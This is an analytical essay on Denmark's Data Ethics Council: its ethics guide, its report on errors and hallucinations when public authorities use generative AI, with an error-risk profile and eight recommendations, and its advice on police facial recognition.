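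Busse's answer is also in some tension with the guide, because he leaves the choice to society and the guide leaves it to whoever runs the project. The council took the question to a wider group at two conferences on 21 and 22 September 2026. The programme in Aarhus University's *Algorithmic Bias* included talks by the police, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the pension fund ATP on their experience with bias, and a debate among politicians on whether the answer lies in new laws, new technology or better use of existing tools.

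### Tools for particular workplaces

The 2021 guide is general, and the council has since developed tools for narrower settings. Dataetisk Råd's *Generativ AI og offentlige myndigheder* (2025), a set of slides presented to parliament's digitalisation committee, introduced the error-risk profile for generative AI and outlined the council's plans for 2025. The plans included the project on AI in health and welfare, the conversation game about employee data, and an update of the data-ethical principles.

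The health and welfare project ran in spring 2025 and led to a report on responsible AI in the sector. The council relied on this report in its response to the elder-care bill, Dataetisk Råd's *Høringssvar til høring over udkast til lov om ændring af ældreloven* (2025). The report found that AI brings most value when it answers a clear need. It also called for staff, citizens and relatives to take part early and throughout, partly because broad participation can help counter discrimination. In 2021 the council had only suggested that users ask whether the relevant groups had been involved. By 2025 it was recommending participation to lawmakers, along with written assessments of ethical consequences. The same response includes stopping criteria, which address the gap in the older guide shown by the unemployment case.

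On 30 June 2026 the council launched an online tool designed to help employees in health and welfare systematically discuss the dilemmas in their own AI projects. The 2025 game about employee data also relies on conversation, in line with the guide's advice to discuss its questions with others, preferably. Discussion makes sense in a hospital ward or an office, where the people who know how a system works in practice are often not the ones who bought it. It may work less well when the subject is the employer's use of staff data, because employees may hesitate to criticise a system in front of the manager who chose it.

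The planned update of the principles is harder to trace. In December 2025 the council was still using accountability, privacy and self-determination in much the same sense as in 2021, so any update seems to have left the core of the method unchanged.

### Judgement without a formula

Critics can fairly call the method arbitrary. Two careful people can answer every question honestly and reach opposite conclusions, because the council does not say how much weight to give equality against, for example, earlier help for the unemployed. The person doing the weighing also often wants the project to go ahead. The council concedes the first point, writing that nobody can turn the weighing into a formula and that there is seldom an answer key, but that this does not make everything equally right or wrong.

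The council's reply is reasonable. A points system would still depend on judgement, since somebody would have to choose the points, and the result would look more exact than it was. A project also fails the council's steps if its benefit is unrealistic or if less intrusive data would do the same job, whatever weights the user prefers. The reply is weaker on the user's own interest in the outcome. The council asks organisations to be open about their reasons, but the method does not require anyone outside the project to check them. A human rights institute and a complaints board did check the unemployment tool, but only on legal grounds.

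*Ethics in Danish healthcare AI policy* (2025), a study of policy documents, found that Danish policy on AI in health care mostly frames ethics in terms of potential consequences, and concluded that policy should include other views of ethics. The same objection could be made to the guide, because it mainly compares benefits with harmful consequences. Dignity and legal protection can also be duties that no benefit outweighs, but the guide's five steps do not rule out any use of data in advance.

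It is also uncertain how much any such guide changes. In the Norwegian opinion piece *Etiske retningslinjer for kunstig intelligens ser ikke ut til å fungere*, Liland (2026) wrote that organisations have produced hundreds of ethical guidelines for AI over the past ten years and that research suggests they have limited effect. Liland was writing about guidelines in general, and the Danish guide may do better because it gives people questions to work through as well as principles. But the clearest examples of its use come from the council and its chair, in the health data hearing and the elder-care response, and it is hard to find evidence that a company or an authority has changed a project because of the five steps. The council could look for such evidence by asking users of the online tool, some months later, which projects they had altered or dropped.

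## Advice on generative AI and police facial recognition

The council gives firmer advice in its reports on particular technologies than in its general guide. One report covers public authorities' use of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video from a user's instruction. Busse signed the introduction on 8 January 2025, and the council presented the findings to parliament's digitalisation committee on 5 February.

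The council decided in 2024 to study a single problem, the risk that generative AI makes errors. Busse explained that citizens must be able to trust authorities to inform them and handle their cases correctly. Six members, including Christiane Vejlø, formed a reference group, assisted by Frej Klem Thomsen, a project leader in the secretariat. The council also consulted five public bodies that had been quick to try the technology: the pension fund ATP, the Environmental Protection Agency and the municipalities of Gladsaxe, Vejle and Aarhus. Researchers, the Norwegian Consumer Council and two managers at Microsoft's Danish subsidiary also contributed. The practical examples therefore came mostly from early adopters, and authorities that had tried the technology and given it up might have reported different experiences.

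Nobody had a full picture of what authorities were doing with generative AI, because the law did not require them to disclose it. Using a survey by the online outlet Version2, the council counted 69 of Denmark's 98 municipalities working with the technology in the summer of 2024, though many were only exploring or testing it.

### Where errors matter

A language model builds text piece by piece from continuations that its training makes likely. It can therefore produce a fluent, detailed answer with no basis in fact, which specialists call a hallucination. The council illustrates this with an experiment by the American researcher Ethan Mollick, who asked a model how dinosaurs built a civilisation and how we can prove it today. The model replied that there was no evidence for one. When Mollick added the words "successfully" and "already" to the question, the model described dinosaurs that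 lived in colonies and used tools.

An authority can reduce such errors by making the model's answers less random and letting it draw on the authority's own documents. The answers then depend on those documents being correct and up to date. The council concluded that no authority can eliminate errors, but that their number and weight vary greatly between six uses:

| Use | Typical errors | The council's view |
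|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Unsuitable ideas | Often modest problems, because a person can discard them |
| Editing text | Missed mistakes, new mistakes, changed meaning | Often modest problems, because the writer can reject changes |
| Drafting text to an employee's instructions | False statements, text unfit for its purpose | Depends on the text and on how carefully the employee revises it |
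| Finding information | Wrong answers, or refusal to give an available answer | More serious when citizens use the system themselves |
| Summarising material | Invented, missing or wrongly weighted information | The most challenging use in Denmark at the time |
| Assessing the facts of a case | Wrong or imprecise assessments | Probably the most controversial use, with no known Danish examples |

The council used generative AI to proofread the report and noted at the front that the suggested corrections contained 19 errors. It did not give the total number of suggestions, so the tool's error rate is unknown. These errors are a good example of mistakes that do no harm because somebody catches them.

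### The error-risk profile

To compare uses, the council developed what it calls an error-risk profile. The profile covers how many errors a system makes and of what kind, how likely people are to catch them, how much the remaining errors influence what people do, and which decisions they affect. Together, these factors can matter more than the error rate alone.

A chatbot that tells citizens which documents to include with an application can have a higher risk profile than an AI tool that employees use to polish letters, even if the chatbot is more accurate. If the editing tool makes 10,000 suggestions and 5 per cent are wrong, there are 500 bad suggestions. If employees reject nine in ten of them, 50 remain, most of them clumsy sentences. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 2 per cent are wrong, there are only 200 wrong answers. But if citizens notice one in ten of them, 180 remain,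 and some citizens will send in an incomplete application.

Many guidelines rely on staff to catch errors, and the council is right to doubt that this is enough. To check a summary properly, an employee normally has to read the original material, which takes the time the summary was meant to save. A caseworker cannot check a chatbot's answer before a citizen reads it. Bias may be visible only in a statistical analysis of many texts. People who use a machine every day may also come to trust it too much.

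Testing the system in advance is also difficult. A spam filter's mistakes are easy to count, but a document can have many good summaries, and experts may disagree about which is best. The council describes automated tests that measure, for example, how closely a summary matches its source, but the best tools of 2024 for detecting hallucinations found only about three in four. People therefore often have to judge many examples or deliberately try to make the system fail. This is expensive, and an authority may have to repeat it whenever it changes the underlying model.

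### How many errors are acceptable?

The council found no answer to this question in existing guidelines, so it considered three possible standards. The simplest is a fixed limit on the share of errors. A limit of zero would rule out every system and hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. A limit of, say, 0.1 per cent might still force an authority to reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than its employees.

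Another standard is that AI must make no more errors than the current way of working. But then the authorities that already make the most mistakes would find it easiest to introduce AI. It also ignores better alternatives, as well as benefits that might justify a few more errors, such as many more citizens getting an answer from a chatbot. The council's third option is to reject a system if some alternative has a better overall balance of advantages and drawbacks. This is the most convincing option in principle but the hardest to apply, because somebody has to assess all the alternatives.

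The council's own position is closest to the third standard. It wants authorities to compare a system's risks with those of relevant alternatives, always including current practice and other designs for the system. If an authority's current work is below what society should accept, the authority may not defend a poor system by pointing out that the current work is even worse.

This is sensible, but it leaves open when a municipality should stop. The council instead asks the government for guidelines on how authorities should set thresholds for acceptable risk. This is practical because 98 municipalities should not each have to solve the same problem. Still, the council had called the question central, and it could have suggested a threshold for at least one common use.

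### The eight recommendations

The council addressed six recommendations to authorities and two to the government:

1. Begin with low-risk uses, and involve the people affected in developing and evaluating systems.
2. Distinguish between high-risk and low-risk systems, and use generative AI only with sufficient measures to limit errors.
3. Assess the error-risk profile systematically for each use.
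4. Test a system more thoroughly the higher the rest of its risk profile is.
5. Explain how employees check the output, and give them the resources to do it.
6. Before launch, set up ways to identify, document, disclose and correct errors.
7. The government should develop common guidelines on the risk of errors.
8. The government should create a national public register of the generative AI systems that authorities use.

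The words "the rest of" in the fourth recommendation avoid circularity. An authority cannot base the amount of testing on the error rate, because it needs the tests to measure that rate. But it can know before testing whether employees will check the output and how important the decisions are.

The sixth recommendation probably matters most to a citizen who has received a wrong answer. The council suggests that authorities keep the relevant material, tell those affected, give them somewhere to complain, and have procedures for compensation. These measures are more useful than a general promise of human oversight because they deal with the errors that get through.

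The register would fill the knowledge gap the council encountered in its own research. It would build on experience from cities such as Helsinki and Amsterdam and show at least what data each system uses, how it works technically and how it fits into the authority's work. This minimum does not include the error-risk profile, so a journalist or a neighbouring municipality could look up which model a chatbot runs on without learning how often it is wrong.

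The government's planned 2026 bill on AI in public authorities was an obvious opportunity to act on both requests. Dataetisk Råd published no press release on the bill between February and September 2026, though it may have answered a consultation without announcing it. The bill also matters because the council had set aside the special problems of AI that assesses cases, since it knew of no Danish authority using generative AI this way. That was reasonable in a report about current practice, but it left out the use where errors could harm citizens most.

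### Newer models and larger risks

The council's figures are for 2024 models. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, the best models answered 86–89 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 90 per cent for human experts in their own fields. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, they scored 80–82 per cent, while people typically scored about 94 per cent. In a standard test of summarisation, the best models introduced errors into about 1–4 per cent of summaries, and many others into 5–30 per cent.

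Models have become much more capable since then, so these figures do not show how often AI makes such errors in late 2026. But a more capable model is not always more reliable at a particular task. In the November 2024 results that the council reproduced, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model built for harder reasoning, made errors in 3.3 per cent of summaries, compared with 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An authority that switches to a stronger model still needs to test it on the authority's own material.

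Lower error rates weaken the case for caution in uses where mistakes were the main objection, but they do not affect the council's arguments about who can catch an error, which decisions it influences and how a citizen can complain. If the chatbot in the earlier example made half as many mistakes, 90 wrong answers would still go unnoticed. Better models may make checking worse, because an employee who has seen hundreds of correct summaries is less likely to read the next one closely. Modern systems can also carry out long tasks by themselves, which gives people fewer natural points to step in.

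The council also lists risks of generative AI that go far beyond administrative errors, including copyright infringement, environmental damage, job losses, stronger technology oligopolies and existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could solve a wide range of problems at a human level. It explains that prominent researchers consider language models dangerously close to AGI, and that such a system might start improving itself at an accelerating pace. Some researchers fear that this could quickly produce a superintelligence that threatens humanity. The council attributes these views to others and neither endorses nor rejects them.

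It does not discuss existential risk further. When it considers which problems concern an individual authority, it refers questions about copyright, the environment and jobs mainly to politicians, but does not say who should deal with existential risk. The shorter list of problems before the recommendations also omits the risk. Busse does not mention it in his introduction, where he calls generative AI a groundbreaking technology that raises many complex ethical challenges. His comments on AI in September 2026 were about bias.

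Leaving out superintelligence does not weaken the eight recommendations, because a municipality choosing a chatbot can do little about it. But the council also advises parliament and the government, which can support international rules and safety research. Its mandate to consider society's basic values is broad enough to cover such advice. The council has had more reason to address the subject since January 2025, because AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that develop it.

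### Police facial recognition

At the February meeting the council also announced projects on online age verification and police facial recognition. It published its advice on the first on 24 October 2025, calling age verification a necessary step and making six recommendations on how to protect children while respecting everyone's privacy. The checks also affect adults, because a website has to check every user's age to keep children out.

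The report on facial recognition followed on 3 December. The council concluded that police use can be ethically defensible only in four narrow and clearly defined situations. It recommended banning the most intrusive forms, including real-time recognition in public places and the identification of people during physical encounters with the police.

Danish police had recently gained wider access to the technology. Christensen and Lentz (2025) report in *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse* that the Ministry of Justice announced in June 2024 that a trial in cases of child sexual abuse would become permanent. Software would scan the material, and an investigator would make the final identification. Christensen and Lentz also examine a second permitted use, searching for suspects in serious violent crimes. According to Ritzau's *Danish police granted facial recognition use*, the government and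 four other parties agreed to let the police search images and video more quickly in serious cases, but excluded real-time recognition.

The council designed its error-risk profile for generative AI, but the profile also helps to explain why real-time facial recognition differs from searching recorded footage. Suppose a system wrongly matches one face in 10,000. If an investigator searches for a suspect in footage showing 200 people, there is about a 2 per cent chance of a false match, and she can check it before police act on it. If a live camera is used to search for the same suspect among 50,000 passers-by a day, it will produce about five false matches a day, and officers have to act on them quickly. An officer who uses the system to identify someone standing in front of him also has to act quickly.

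Better software would reduce this problem. The stronger objection is that even a perfect system would check the face of everyone who walked past, including people on their way to a demonstration, a clinic or a church. Privacy and freedom of assembly, two of the council's ten values, therefore support a ban on real-time use even if the police never stop the wrong person.

Datatilsynet, the data protection agency, raised a different kind of objection in *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse til retshåndhævende formål*, a letter written after the police answered its questions in September 2024. The agency noted that the police had begun a pilot project without preparing an impact assessment. The Copenhagen force ran the pilot to make better use of video it had collected. The police later wrote an assessment for the pilot, and on 17 November 2025 Datatilsynet replied that it was thorough and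 met the legal requirements but seemed to rate the likelihood of several risks too low.

The police could use facial recognition to investigate murder, attempted murder, serious violence, rape and "similar offences", and Datatilsynet was mainly concerned about the last category. The police listed arson, child abduction and harassment of public employees as possible examples, but said the list was not exhaustive. They wanted room for other crimes that were especially serious because of the method or the number of offenders, and for offences that parliament might create or treat more severely in future. Datatilsynet said there must be no doubt about when the police may use the technology. It urged them to specify the offences, preferably by law, and recommended internal guidelines for deciding individual cases.

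A precise statute could satisfy Datatilsynet's objection, even if it covered many crimes. It would not satisfy the council if it permitted real-time recognition, because the council objects to the practice as well as to unclear rules. Both bodies want firm limits, as does the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which recommends in *Police use of facial recognition* that the police use the technology only with a clear and precise legal basis.

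The proposed ban on real-time use would not have stopped the pilot. Biometric Update's *Denmark announces increased budget for policing including facial recognition* includes an assurance from the justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, that the pilot did not use live recognition. A ban would make that a rule for later governments too. The think tank Justitia also favoured a national ban, pointing out that EU rules on police use of facial recognition would not apply in Denmark unless the country opted in. If politicians allowed real-time use anyway, Justitia wanted it limited to a very few cases of imminent danger to life.

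That exception is the best argument against an absolute ban. If someone has abducted a child and may be taking her through a railway station, a search of yesterday's video could come too late. Hummelgaard has not asked for real-time powers in the pilot, but he argues more generally that the police need effective tools to solve serious crimes. Sweden has gone further. In *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet) supported a law that lets the police use real-time recognition when absolutely necessary, for example to find a suspected victim of kidnapping or human trafficking.

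The evidence for large benefits is weaker. The Rockwool Foundation, a Danish research organisation, states its finding in the title *Experiences with facial recognition from abroad indicate little effect*. A small overall effect does not rule out great value in a few cases, such as finding the abducted child, but it makes wide use harder to justify. Better evidence may soon come from Sweden. In August, Gräsberg (2026) reported in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* that real-time recognition would be in use by the autumn in Malmö, across the strait from Copenhagen. If the Swedish police publish how many people they find and how many they stop by mistake, Danish politicians can judge what benefits they would lose under a ban, but they will still have to decide how much privacy to give up.
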